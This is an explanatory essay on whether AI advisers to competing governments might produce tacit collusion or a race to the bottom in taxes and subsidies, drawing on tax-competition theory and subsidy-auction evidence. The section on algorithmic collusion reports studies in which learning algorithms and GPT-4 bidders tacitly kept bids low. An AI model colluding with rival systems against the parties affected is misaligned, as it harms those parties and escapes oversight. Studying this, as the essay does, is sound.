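# Would AI advisers push competing governments toward collusion or a race to the bottom?

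## What does it mean for governments to collude or to race to the bottom?

When two states want the same factory, each can offer a lower tax, a subsidy or looser regulation. Economists call it fiscal competition when governments use taxes, subsidies or public spending to attract firms, capital or people from other jurisdictions. A jurisdiction is any government that sets its own taxes, subsidies or rules, such as a city, state or country.

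Suppose officials in both states consult an AI adviser before they make an offer. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a tax, subsidy or rule to officials who make the decision themselves. It might recommend a modest offer, on the grounds that a large one would only provoke the other state, or it might recommend topping the other state's offer. If both advisers tend to recommend modest offers, the winner gets the factory cheaply, but it may pay as much as the factory is worth if both tend to recommend topping the other's offer.

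In a race to the bottom, rivals undercut or outbid each other until all are worse off than if all had held back. Rivals can hold back through explicit coordination, an open agreement such as a treaty, a compact between states or matching laws. They can also hold back without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't, which is called tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, stresses that tacit collusion doesn't require the parties to communicate. Two AI advisers could therefore produce it without ever exchanging a message.

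### Tax rates, subsidies and standards

Governments compete for firms in several ways, and restraint means something different in each. A posted tax rate is public and applies to every firm in the jurisdiction, so a state that cuts its rate to win one factory also gives up revenue from the firms it already has. If the cut draws a firm from a neighbouring state, the neighbour loses revenue too. This loss is a fiscal externality, which is a gain or loss that one jurisdiction's tax or subsidy causes in another's budget.

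A government makes a subsidy bid to a single firm. In *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, the economist Cailin Slattery (2021) writes that such a bid can include tax abatements, grants, cheap loans, land, infrastructure, and even relaxed regulation. Tennessee won a Volkswagen assembly plant in 2008 with a package worth about $558 million, including worker training and road construction. The runner-up, Huntsville, Alabama, had offered at least $386 million. In a book chapter of the same name, Slattery (2023) argues that an auction closely approximates how state and local governments compete for firms.

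Regulatory standards are the third field, and the evidence for a race is weakest here. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. A race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely. Where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonization or imitation, so matching rules are poor evidence of either a race or collusion.

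Competition over subsidies and competition over tax rates affect each other. Slattery used some 400 American subsidy deals to estimate what firms care about. If the winning state raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point, it needs to offer about $11 million more in subsidies to attract an average-sized manufacturer, according to *Bidding for Firms*, her summary of the work in Microeconomic Insights. States that held back on subsidies could presumably still compete on tax rates.

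### One factory, one round

In the simplest example, two states offer subsidies to attract a plant that is worth, say, $100 million in future revenue to either one. Both make their offers at the same time, in whole millions of dollars. The firm takes the higher offer and tosses a coin if the two are equal.

If both states offer 10, each wins half the time. The winner keeps 90, so each expects 45. But a state that offers 11 while the other stays at 10 wins for certain and keeps 89. It gains 44, the other state loses 45, and the firm collects the remaining 1. The other state can reason the same way and offer 12. The bidding stops only at or just under 100, where the winner keeps almost nothing.

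When both states offer 100, neither can do better by changing only its own offer, because a lower offer loses the plant and a higher one costs more than the plant is worth. A set of choices with that property is a Nash equilibrium. (Because offers move in whole steps, both offering 99 is also an equilibrium. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note the same thing about an auction of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.) If the game is played once, it therefore ends in a race to the bottom, and the two states keep nothing between them instead of the 90 they would have kept through mutual restraint.

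### The same contest every round

Now suppose a new plant of the same kind comes up every round, with no known last round. Each state can base its offer on what the other did before. Suppose both follow this rule: offer 10 as long as everyone has offered 10, but if anyone ever offers more, offer 100 from then on.

Whether the rule holds depends on how much the states care about later rounds. The discount factor, written d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A state that sticks to the rule expects 45 now, 45d from the next round, 45d² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 45/(1 − d). A state that breaks the rule keeps 89 now and nothing afterwards. Restraint lasts if

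45/(1 − d) ≥ 89, which means d ≥ 44/89, or about 0.49.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for two sellers who share a market at a high price, and get exactly 1/2. The factory figure is slightly lower only because outbidding costs a whole unit. With n sellers, their threshold is 1 − 1/n. Restraint is harder with more rivals because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the rest. With ten states, each expects 9 a round from holding back but could still take 89 by outbidding the others, so d must be at least 80/89, or about 0.90.

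The discount factor can also be turned into an interest rate per round, R, with d = 1/(1 + R):

| States bidding | Expected gain per round if all offer 10 | Lowest d at which restraint lasts | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0.49 | 102% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.66 | 51% |
| 5 | 18 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 11% |

These conditions are easy to meet when contests are frequent. With 5% annual interest and one plant a year, d is about 0.95, and even ten states could hold back. If a comparable plant comes up only every five years, d falls to about 0.78, and two or three states could still hold back but five could not.

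The example assumes equal valuations, visible bids and permanent retaliation. The last assumption matters most. Two states that are each losing 45 a round have an obvious reason to make peace, and if both expect a quick peace, the threat of retaliation is weak. The threshold for two states rises to about 0.61 if the bidding war lasts two rounds before both return to 10, and to about 0.98 if it lasts only one.

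Bids must be visible because a state cannot punish an offer it never hears about. Slattery treats American subsidy contests as open in this sense because the firm goes back and forth between states and tells each what the others have offered, though it has an incentive to exaggerate those offers. Restraint requires less information if two bidders take turns winning, since each has to know only who won the last auction. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) analyzes this case, in which the threshold is about 0.62 when bids move in small steps. Secrecy and the short horizons of elected officials would both change the numbers.

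When states value a plant differently, some may also not want a truce at all. In a two-state example of Slattery's, a firm would earn 10 in State 1 and 7 in State 2, while the plant is worth 3 to State 1 and 7 to State 2. Without subsidies, the firm goes to State 1 and State 2 gets nothing. With bidding, State 1 drops out at 3, and State 2 wins with an offer just above 6 and keeps a little under 1. Even a state that would sometimes win a plant under a truce may be hard to keep in it. By the formula in Ivaldi and colleagues, a state with a share s of the joint gains needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep to the truce, so a state that expects one plant in five needs about 0.80, even against a single rival.

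### What can last and what will happen

If two states have a discount factor of 0.6, both can keep offering 0, 10, 30 or 70, because the threshold discount factor stays below one half whatever the common offer is. Both offering 100 every round can also last. The folk theorem generalizes this result. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that with two players, or with more under a technical condition, sufficiently patient players can reach any individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. Payoffs are individually rational, roughly, when each player gets at least what it could secure on its own.

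So we can conclude from the arithmetic that restraint is possible between these states, but very little about whether it will occur. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call this body of work "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Between human officials, habit, history or a phone call might determine which outcome occurs. With AI advisers, the outcome depends at least partly on how the system arrives at its recommendation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) similarly treats pricing algorithms as a means of selecting one equilibrium among many.

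Two experiments on a game almost identical to the factory contest show how much this can matter. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran two bidders with equal, constant values through a million auctions, and repeated this a thousand times. The bidders used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the one-round equilibrium both would bid just under full value, but their bids averaged 0.24 of it. When the bidders also learned the lowest bid that would have won, and used it to update their estimates for every possible bid, their bids rose to nearly full value. The bidders kept no record of past bids, so they could not have kept bids low by threatening retaliation. The low bids were therefore not tacit collusion in the strict sense used above, although the auctioneer lost just as much money.

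In March 2024, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 as the bidders. GPT-4 is a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers instructions written in ordinary language. All the bidders were told to maximise long-run profit. Some were also told that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more auctions. The first group often bid well below value and earned on average 11.5% of the item's value per round, while the second bid roughly full value and earned 0.6%. In the factory example, that one-sentence difference in instructions would separate states that keep 11.5 a round from states that keep almost nothing. The first group bid low even though the bidders always learned the lowest winning bid, the same information that had made the Q-learning bidders compete.

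In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove which outcomes persist when players learn from experience. Each player in their model holds beliefs about the others and tests them against what it observes. It sometimes tries new beliefs even when its current ones fit, and does so more often when it is doing badly. The worst-off player is then the most likely to upset the current arrangement, so play settles where the worst-off player does as well as possible. When sellers who choose quantities learn this way, and have enough patience, long enough memories and good enough information, every outcome that persists gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium would. A designer who builds a player to explore more readily can also shift play towards equilibria that are better for that player.

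Bichler and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the deployment as well as the model. The deployment includes the model's instructions, the history it sees, how often it acts and the form of its output. Under some deployments, their language-model sellers sustained high prices, while under others prices drifted down towards the one-round equilibrium.

None of the players in these studies was a government, so the studies don't establish how large any effect on real subsidy offers would be. For now, only the logic carries over to AI advisers: patient rivals have many stable outcomes open to them, and small design choices can decide which one they reach.

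### Who pays when rivals hold back

Most research on algorithmic collusion is about sellers, and it is easy to carry its conclusions over to governments with the sign wrong. Sellers who collude keep prices supracompetitive, that is, above the one-round Nash equilibrium price, and their customers pay. In a subsidy contest the states are the ones bidding. Competition drives their offers up, and collusion shows itself as low offers. (A tax rate behaves more like a price, since governments that hold back keep it high.)

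Colluding governments are like a bidding ring, a group of bidders in an auction who keep their bids low together. *Bidding rings and the winner's curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2008) describes collusion as making the bidders better off by transferring gains from the seller to the ring. In the factory example, the seller is the firm. It collects 100 when the states compete and 10 when they hold back, and the winning state keeps the other 90. *Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) finds something close to the competitive outcome in American data, where states compete away the surplus and transfer all of the rents to firms. Restraint would take money from those firms, and whether the public would be better off depends partly on whether competition had pushed subsidies too high or taxes too low.

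A ring also differs somewhat from a seller cartel, even though the thresholds are nearly the same in theory. Peter Carstensen argues in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2021) that members of a buyer cartel have less incentive to defect than members of a seller cartel, and that buyer cartels can include more participants and use tacit collusion more readily. He was writing about commercial buyers. If states bidding for plants are like them in this respect, experiments on sellers would tend to understate how easily governments could keep their bids down.

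## Does competition for mobile capital push taxes too low?

Keeping tax rates up together would benefit the public only if competition between governments pushes those rates too low. Many economists think it does. Others think competition is one of the few things that stop governments from taxing too much, and they would see governments not undercutting each other as a cartel against taxpayers.

### Why a region would tax capital too little

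The standard argument comes from *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986). It models a country with many identical regions and a fixed stock of capital. Capital moves to wherever it earns the most after tax, but land can't move. Each region's residents own its land and an equal share of the country's capital, and its government wants to make them as well off as possible. The government pays for public services by taxing each unit of capital in its region. It can also charge every resident a flat fee, called a head tax, up to a fixed limit.

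Each region is too small to affect the after-tax return on capital, r, so its government treats r as given. It also assumes that other regions won't respond to what it does. Firms in the region invest until the last unit of capital adds r + T to output, where T is the tax per unit. If T goes up, some capital no longer earns enough to cover both r and the tax, so it leaves.

The capital that stays must still earn r after tax, or it would leave too, so local landowners bear the cost. If the region has K units of capital, they lose K for every unit added to T. The government gains less than that, because part of its tax base has gone. It collects only K(1 − e), where e is the elasticity of local capital with respect to the tax, meaning the percentage of capital that leaves when the tax rises by 1%. Each unit of revenue therefore costs residents 1/(1 − e), and the government raises the tax only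 until

U_g/U_c = 1/(1 − e).

Here U_g is what residents gain from one more unit of public services, and U_c is what they gain from one more unit of private consumption.

Say a region has 1,000 units of capital, taxes each at 0.10, and has an e of 0.2. It collects 100. If it raises the tax by 1%, to 0.101, landowners lose 1, but two units of capital leave, so revenue rises by only about 0.8. Residents therefore pay 1 for 0.8 of public services, or 1.25 per unit. The two units that left pay 0.10 each in other regions, whose revenue rises by 0.2. If we include this fiscal externality, the country as a whole gives up 1 and receives 1. Each government ignores its neighbours' 0.2, so it stops raising the tax when another unit of services is worth 1.25, even though that unit costs the country only 1.

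If all the regions raised the tax together, capital could not avoid the increase by moving. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that r would fall by exactly the amount of the increase, and every region would keep its capital. Residents would then give up one unit of private consumption for a unit of services that they value at 1.25. As in the factory contest, all the governments would be better off raising the tax together, even though each is right not to raise it alone.

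This result depends little on who uses the services. Regions also provide too little of the services that firms need, unless better services sharply reduce the amount of capital that the tax drives away. The limit on the head tax matters more. Without that limit, each government would leave capital untaxed and pay for the efficient level of services with the head tax.

John Wilson published a similar model in the same year, with a more complicated production structure. Reviewing the field in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, Devereux and Loretz (2012) write that both models predict a tax rate of zero, which the data clearly contradict. That overstates the result of Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, in which the rate is zero only if the region can raise all the money it needs in another way. Otherwise the rate is positive but too low. Devereux and Loretz also review later models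 with fewer countries, in which rates are higher because capital becomes less productive as more of it moves into one place. When the countries differ in size, the smaller one cuts its rate further.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that if all other countries cut their statutory corporate tax rate by one percentage point, a typical country's corporate tax base shrinks by 3.7%, according to International Tax Review's *The IMF's new paper on spillovers*.

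### The case for competition

Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) is about people who move rather than capital. Economists at the time, including Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, held that no market could reveal how much people want public services. Tiebout answered that households reveal it when they choose where to live. Families willing to pay for good schools pick a town with good schools and high taxes, while those who don't want them pick a cheaper town. Tax rates then differ because residents of different towns want different services. A town with low taxes isn't undercutting the others, and a common tax rate would force people to pay for services they don't want.

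This works under strong assumptions: households can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. As the overview *Tiebout Model* points out, Tiebout himself called it "an extreme model" and didn't mean it to describe how people really sort themselves.

William Fischel (2000), in *Municipal Corporations, Homeowners, and the Benefit View of the Property Tax*, extends the argument to property taxes. He argues that if towns also control building through zoning, the property tax works like a price for local services and is efficient, at least compared with a statewide or federal tax that funds the same services. By the same logic, a firm that receives roads and policing worth what it pays in tax has no reason to leave, and the problem in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model disappears. Zodrow and Mieszkowski knew of this argument but rejected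 it because they thought zoning was too imprecise to stop the tax from affecting investment. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, also found large inefficiencies when they calibrated a model with many towns, mobile households and property taxes. The argument seems weaker still for corporate income tax, since a firm's bill depends on its profits and has little to do with its use of roads.

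The other defence of competition holds even if taxes don't work like prices. Brennan and Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, start from a government that wants as much revenue as it can get, which they call Leviathan. Zodrow and Mieszkowski rule this out by assuming that governments care only about residents. Against a Leviathan, the threat that people and firms will leave can partly or fully replace a constitutional limit on taxation, so Brennan and Buchanan see a federation of competing states as a safeguard. On this view tax harmonisation is a cartel in which governments agree not to compete and taxpayers pay more for the same services, much as customers do when sellers collude. The extra 25% cost of raising a unit of revenue in the example above is then useful, because it restrains a government that would otherwise spend too much.

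There is some anecdotal support for this. *Interstate tax competition*, an article published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, describes how New York reacted to competition from states with lower taxes. In 1979 its governor, Hugh Carey, wrote that the state had held spending increases far below inflation and cut taxes three years in a row. This shows only that competition can restrain spending, which both sides accept. We can't tell from it whether New Yorkers would have valued the spending more than the tax cuts.

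### What decides between the two views

Jeremy Edwards and Michael Keen (1996), in *Tax competition and Leviathan*, put both views into one model. Their governments care about residents, but also about spending that benefits only the people in office. If all of these governments slightly raised the tax on capital from the rates that competition had produced, residents would gain as long as e is larger than w, the share of the extra revenue that officials waste.

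The reason follows from the earlier arithmetic. When all governments raise the tax together, each unit of revenue costs residents 1. Of that unit, 1 − w goes to public services, and competition has left the last unit of services worth 1/(1 − e). Residents therefore gain if

(1 − w)/(1 − e) > 1, which means e > w.

With e = 0.2, residents break even when officials waste 20% of the extra revenue. If officials waste 10%, residents get services worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 for every unit they pay, compared with only 0.875 if officials waste 30%.

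The formula depends on how much of the additional revenue a government would waste. A government could waste much of its current budget and still spend the next million on schools, or spend its current budget well and waste the next million. The formula also applies only to a small joint tax increase, because services are worth less as governments provide more of them. It also assumes that capital stays within the group. Ian Parry notes in *How Large Are the Welfare Costs of Tax Competition?* that competition does less harm if capital can easily leave the whole bloc, since a joint increase would then drive some of it out.

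So each side could be right about different governments. Nobody observes w directly, which makes it hard to tell which side is right about a particular government. Devereux and Loretz point out that to test for underprovision, researchers would need to know the best level of public services and whether the government is acting in its citizens' interest.

### Do governments react to each other's tax rates?

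Researchers have mostly studied an easier question, which is how much a government changes its own tax rate when other governments raise theirs by one percentage point. If the change is positive, rates move together, and one cut tends to cause others. If it's negative, a government raises its rate when its rivals cut theirs. Taxes can be too low in either case. They also end up too low in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, where no region responds to any other.

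But neighbours often change their taxes at the same time for other reasons. A recession may hit all of them. Voters may also judge their government by comparing its taxes with those of its neighbours, which economists call yardstick competition. Either would make rates move together even if no capital crossed a border.

The best-known evidence on countries comes from *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008). They studied 21 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 1982 to 1999. They separated the statutory rate, which affects where multinationals report their profits, from the effective marginal rate, the tax on an additional investment after deductions, which affects how much firms invest. Countries responded to each other's changes in both rates. When other countries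 cut their statutory rates by 10 percentage points, a country cut its own by about 7. In a 2002 version of the paper, they also found that high-tax countries responded more strongly.

Countries responded to one another in this way only if they had no capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders. We'd expect this if governments were worried about losing capital, but yardstick competition doesn't easily explain it. Devereux and colleagues' model predicted a fall in tax rates that tracked the actual fall, and they concluded that the removal of capital controls accounted for almost all of the predicted fall.

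*Tax Competition among U.S. States* (Chirinko and Wilson, 2017) found a different pattern in data on 48 American states from 1965 to 2006. Many states cut taxes on capital in this period. For example, no state had an investment tax credit in 1968, and 24 states had introduced one by 2006. With a simple method, Chirinko and Wilson found that states followed each other. The result changed sign when they allowed for delay, because capital takes years to move, and allowed national events to affect each state differently. When other states raised their investment credits by one point, a state cut its own by 0.62 to 0.69 points. For the corporate tax rate, the response was usually between −0.22 and −0.31, with p-values around 0.10, and it was close to zero in data from after 1976.

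Their explanation is that when a neighbour raises its tax, capital moves in and enlarges the tax base, and residents may prefer to take some of the windfall as a tax cut. They quote Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin, who boasted in 2011 that his state was lowering taxes while Illinois was raising them. If they are right, states cut taxes over these decades mostly because the same events affected all of them, and a ban on tax competition would have done little to prevent the cuts. The evidence for this is stronger for investment credits than for corporate tax rates.

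Raphaël Parchet (2014), in *Are Local Tax Rates Strategic Complements or Strategic Substitutes?*, separated cause from coincidence more cleanly. Swiss residents pay income tax to both their municipality and their canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state. When a canton changes its rate, the total tax changes in all its municipalities, so a municipality just across the border has neighbours whose taxes have risen or fallen. Parchet used these changes to study 1,047 municipalities within 10 kilometres of a cantonal border, from 1983 to 2012. Standard methods suggested that the municipalities followed their neighbours, with responses between 0.41 and 0.66. His own method gave −0.50, meaning that if the neighbours' average rate rose by 10 points, a municipality cut its rate by 5. However, municipalities did tend to match large tax cuts.

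Parchet studied the tax on very high personal incomes, so his results are about rich people moving, not factories. In the published version, Parchet (2019) shows that a negative response makes sense if public services have economies of scale. Presumably a municipality that gains taxpayers can provide the same services at a lower tax rate.

More recent work on Germany suggests the opposite. *Identifying Tax-Setting Responses from Local Fiscal Policy Programs* (2023) also uses tax changes with an outside cause, in this case municipalities joining state debt-reduction programmes. For each point that these municipalities changed their taxes, others changed theirs by 0.3 to 0.7 points in the same direction, depending on the tax and the state. This happened with property taxes as well as corporate taxes. Land and buildings can't move, so some of this may be imitation or yardstick competition rather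 than competition for capital.

Rates therefore seem to move together among countries with open capital markets and among German municipalities. They seem to move in opposite directions among American states and, except after large cuts, among Swiss municipalities near cantonal borders. Parchet also cites studies that found no reaction among Finnish municipalities and Ohio localities. Part of the disagreement comes from methods, since both Chirinko and Wilson and Parchet got positive responses from their own data when they used the usual methods. But methods can't explain all of it, because the German study also relied on changes with an outside cause and still found that municipalities followed one another.

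Reviews that combine many studies reach similar conclusions. Philipp Heimberger, in *Corporate tax competition*, pooled 604 estimates from 33 studies and concluded that governments do compete over corporate taxes, but that the estimates depend heavily on how researchers set up their analysis. *How significant are fiscal interactions in federations?* reports stronger reactions among municipalities and among nations than at the levels in between, which fits the weak results for corporate tax rates in American states.

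### Has the fall in corporate tax rates stopped?

Average corporate tax rates have stopped falling, at least for now. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, the average statutory rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019. It was 21.2% in 2020 and again in 2026, with only slight changes in between. This average covers the Inclusive Framework, the large group of countries that negotiates international tax rules through the OECD. The Tax Foundation (2025), an American research group, covers a larger set of 181 jurisdictions and puts the world average at 40.18% in 1980 and 23.58% in 2025.

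A stable average can hide changes in both directions. Tax Foundation's *Corporate Income Tax Rates in Europe, 2026* (2026) lists Estonia, Lithuania and Slovakia among the countries that have recently raised their rates. BDO's *International corporate and withholding tax changes for 2026*, a summary by an accountancy firm, shows Cyprus's rate rising from 12.5% to 15%, Bhutan's falling from 30% to 22%, and Cape Verde's falling from 21% to 20%, with a further cut to 15% planned by 2030. Cyprus's new rate equals the global minimum tax rate. The minimum tax may be part of the reason the average stopped falling, but governments short of money might have stopped cutting anyway, and the averages can't separate the two explanations.

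Governments also compete in ways the statutory rate doesn't show, including subsidies to single firms. The OECD estimates that tax breaks tied to research spending reduced the effective average tax rate on research and development by 34.8% in 2025. It suggests that competition for highly mobile assets such as patents may explain some research incentives.

Meanwhile, corporate tax revenue has risen. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), a newspaper report on the same OECD publication, gives corporate tax as 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 and 17.3% in 2023. In low-income jurisdictions it grew from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%. So there has been no race to the bottom in the sense of governments collecting almost nothing from companies. Rates could still be too low in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's sense, which depends on how much governments would have collected if they had decided together. The OECD's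 *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) also reports strong growth in multinationals' profits, which could raise revenue even while competition holds rates down.

### Would the public want AI advisers to recommend restraint?

None of this research involves AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose every region in the example has an AI adviser, and all the advisers learn to recommend a slightly higher tax on capital because they expect the others to do the same. Rates rise, capital stays where it is, and every government collects more. If the governments are the kind Zodrow and Mieszkowski had in mind, the public gains 0.25 for each additional unit of revenue. If they waste 30% of it, the public loses 0.125 per unit, even if the tax rates are identical, and Brennan and Buchanan would say the software had helped to build a cartel.

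Officials might also like the recommendation in both cases. Officials who would waste the most money have at least as much reason to accept it as anyone else, so officials' approval is poor evidence that it serves the public.

Restraint could matter even if only some governments took part. In *Limits to Competition*, David Agrawal (2023) compares open agreements in a general model. He finds that a common rate among only some jurisdictions raises more revenue than a minimum rate, which raises more than full harmonisation. If something similar holds for tacit collusion, a few governments with similar AI advisers could raise their revenue even if the others didn't change their behaviour.

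But if a single government held back from competing, others might not follow. If Chirinko and Wilson are right about American states, its neighbours would take the capital it lost and, if anything, lower their own taxes. Their estimates also suggest that a state that undercut the others wouldn't face the retaliation that tacit collusion depends on, because the other states would tend to raise their rates. However, the officials in these estimates made their decisions without AI advisers, and an adviser that recommended matching every cut could change the pattern.

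The adviser's instructions also affect which view applies. An adviser told to maximise revenue would value a unit of revenue equally whether it was wasted or spent on schools, and would ignore the tax's burden on residents. It would be pursuing Leviathan's goal even if the officials it advised did not share it. An adviser told to maximise residents' welfare would have to weigh that burden, and would need an estimate of how well the government spends its money.

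## What happens when governments bid for one firm?

In 2017, American states promised 20 firms more than $6 billion in tax breaks and subsidies, about a third of the states' economic development budgets, according to the 2022 draft of Slattery's *Bidding for Firms*.

### How a deal is made

A firm that plans a new plant usually starts with a long list of possible sites and often hires consultants to shorten it. For the plant that Volkswagen built in Tennessee, a team of 25 consultants began with more than 100 sites. Volkswagen shortlisted 25 sites, negotiated over about a dozen and ended up with three finalists.

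The firm or its consultant then asks the governments of the shortlisted places what they can offer. The project often has a code name, and officials often sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not know at first which firm they are bidding for, and residents may not hear about the offer until the deal is done. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters, many city leaders didn't know what their own cities had offered.

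Each government replies with a package tailored to the firm. The governor and the state's economic development agency decide what the state will offer, the city and county add their share, and the legislature may have to approve the result. Wisconsin's package for Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, was worth almost $5 billion. The largest part was $2.85 billion in corporate tax breaks, which Foxconn would receive in cash because other credits had already cut its state tax bill to almost nothing. The package also included new roads, sales tax breaks, about $1.5 billion from local government and exemptions from some environmental rules. California passed a tax credit just for Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft. Together with an existing research credit, it was worth about $420 million.

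The firm uses each offer to ask the other states for more, so many agencies ask for documents proving that a rival offer is real. Consultants paid on commission earn more when the bidding goes higher. Slattery heard of commissions as large as 30% of the subsidy on small deals, and considers 5–10% more realistic for large ones.

### How Slattery estimates what a firm is worth to a state

The roughly 400 deals in Slattery's data date from 2002 to 2017. The average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, or about $107,000 per job. The number of jobs explains only about 10% of the variation in subsidies, so states must also be paying for other things, or paying more because of competition. To separate these explanations, Slattery searched trade magazines, newspapers and press releases for the runner-up in each contest.

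She treats each contest as a private-value English auction. In an English auction, bidders keep raising their offers until only one is left. "Private-value" means each state knows what the firm is worth to it, and this value differs between states.

The firm cares about its profit in each state as well as the subsidy, so a state with a better location can win with a smaller offer. The runner-up drops out when its offer reaches the firm's full value to it. The winner has to match what the firm would get there, and no more:

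winning subsidy = runner-up's valuation + (firm's profit in the runner-up state − firm's profit in the winning state).

In the earlier two-state example, this gives 3 + (10 − 7) = 6.

Slattery can observe only the winning subsidy, and infers what firms value and what states would pay by comparing deals. Suppose Alabama wins a car plant with a $100 million subsidy and Ohio wins an identical one with $140 million, with South Carolina as the runner-up both times. If the winners differ only in that Alabama has a right-to-work law, which stops unions from requiring workers to pay fees, then the law is worth $40 million to the carmaker. Slattery can compare runners-up in the same way. If Indiana has to pay $300 million to beat Georgia but only $270 million to beat Tennessee, and Georgia differs from Tennessee only in having more unemployment, then states with more unemployment are probably willing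 to pay more for a plant.

A statistical model makes many such comparisons at once. For each deal, it estimates the firm's profit in the runner-up state plus the firm's value to that state. This sum should be the second highest on the shortlist, because the state with the highest sum wins the auction. If we know how the second-highest sum varies across many contests, and how many states took part in each, we can work out how the sums vary across all the bidders. Slattery then removes the firms' estimated profits, which leaves the states' valuations. In the 2022 draft, the median valuation of an average manufacturing project was about $48 million, but one valuation in ten was above $517 million.

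The method did fairly well on the one direct check available. Slattery knew the runner-up's offer in about 25 contests, and these offers had a correlation of 0.82 with the valuations the model predicted.

### Who gains from the bidding?

Slattery then simulated a ban on subsidies. About half the firms would have gone somewhere else, usually to a state where they'd earn more but the government valued them less. Bidding can therefore do some good, because it lets a state that badly needs a plant compensate the firm for a worse location. However, in the published version, bidding raises total welfare (firms' profits plus states' valuations) by less than 5% compared with a ban.

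States pay far more than this for it. Slattery's summary in Microeconomic Insights gives a total of $40 billion in subsidies for $13 billion in additional value to the states, which leaves the states about $27 billion worse off as a group. The 2022 draft has somewhat different numbers, but it shows where the money goes:

| Billions of dollars | Subsidy ban | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the firms to the states that get them | 45.1 | 64.0 |
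| Subsidies paid | 0 | 40.9 |
| Left for the states | 45.1 | 23.1 |
| Firms' profits before subsidies | 94.2 | 79.8 |
| Firms' profits including subsidies | 94.2 | 120.6 |
| Total for states and firms | 139.3 | 143.7 |

Total welfare rises by $4.4 billion, but firms gain about $26 billion and states lose $22 billion. In the published version, consultants' fees alone reduce the welfare gain from 4.3% to 1.2%.

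I would not put much weight on the exact percentage.

The estimated gain was 30% in Slattery's December 2020 draft and about 3% in the 2022 version. The estimate depends on how much states' valuations differ, which nobody observes directly. If the 2022 model leaves out unobserved differences in what firms want, it attributes more of the variation in subsidies to the states, and the gain rises from 3% to 8%. The finding that firms take most or all of the gains is more robust, since it appears in every version.

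The estimates also couldn't have come out negative. Slattery assumes that every state knows exactly what a firm is worth to it and never bids more, so the firm always ends up where the total is highest. She acknowledges this and calls the assumption optimistic about competition. Her analysis of a ban also holds tax rates fixed, although states that lost firms would probably cut theirs.

If AI advisers led every state to hold back, the result might resemble this ban, and some states would lose from it. In the 2022 draft, Alabama won 11 contests for manufacturers but would have won only 6 of them under a ban. New York, California, Texas and Virginia would have kept all their firms or gained some.

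### How close are states to an all-out subsidy war?

In Slattery's model, losing states bid as much as a firm is worth to them. Ferrari and Ossa (2023), in *A quantitative analysis of subsidy competition in the U.S.*, get a different picture from the standard incentives that most medium-sized and larger firms can get. These incentives cost about $45 billion in 2015. In their model of 48 states, a state wants more firms because its residents and businesses can then buy more goods nearby, without paying to transport them from elsewhere.

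They first calculate the subsidy that would be best for each state if no other state reacted. On average it covers 9.6% of firms' costs. It raises real income by 2.2% in the state that offers it and lowers it by about 0.2% in the others, which together lose more than the state gains. (Illinois's neighbours mostly benefit from an Illinois subsidy, because they buy so many goods from Illinois. The losses fall on states further away.)

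In the Nash equilibrium, which Ferrari and Ossa treat as a subsidy war, subsidies average 9.1% of costs and total about $475 billion, roughly ten times the actual amount. Real income falls by 1.1% in the average state. A federal government choosing for the whole country would set state subsidies to zero.

Actual subsidies are much closer to zero than to their level in a full subsidy war. Abolishing them would raise national welfare by only 0.002%, while a full war would lower it by 1.3%. If this is right, AI advisers would achieve very little by encouraging more restraint on these subsidies but could do a lot of damage by encouraging escalation.

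It is less clear why states stop so far short of a war. Ferrari and Ossa suggest that states are "perhaps" cooperating tacitly, and that they may also fear federal intervention if subsidies grew too large. The model may also overestimate how much states gain from attracting firms. Its results are sensitive to how easily buyers can substitute one product for another. Within the range that Ferrari and Ossa consider reasonable, the average loss from a war varies from 0.6% to 2.8%.

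A subsidy war can hurt or help states, depending on the starting point. The losses above assume that a federal subsidy has already corrected for firms charging more than their costs. Without that correction, state subsidies partly offset those markups by lowering prices, and a subsidy war makes every state better off. Ferrari and Ossa see good reasons for both starting points, though they emphasise the first.

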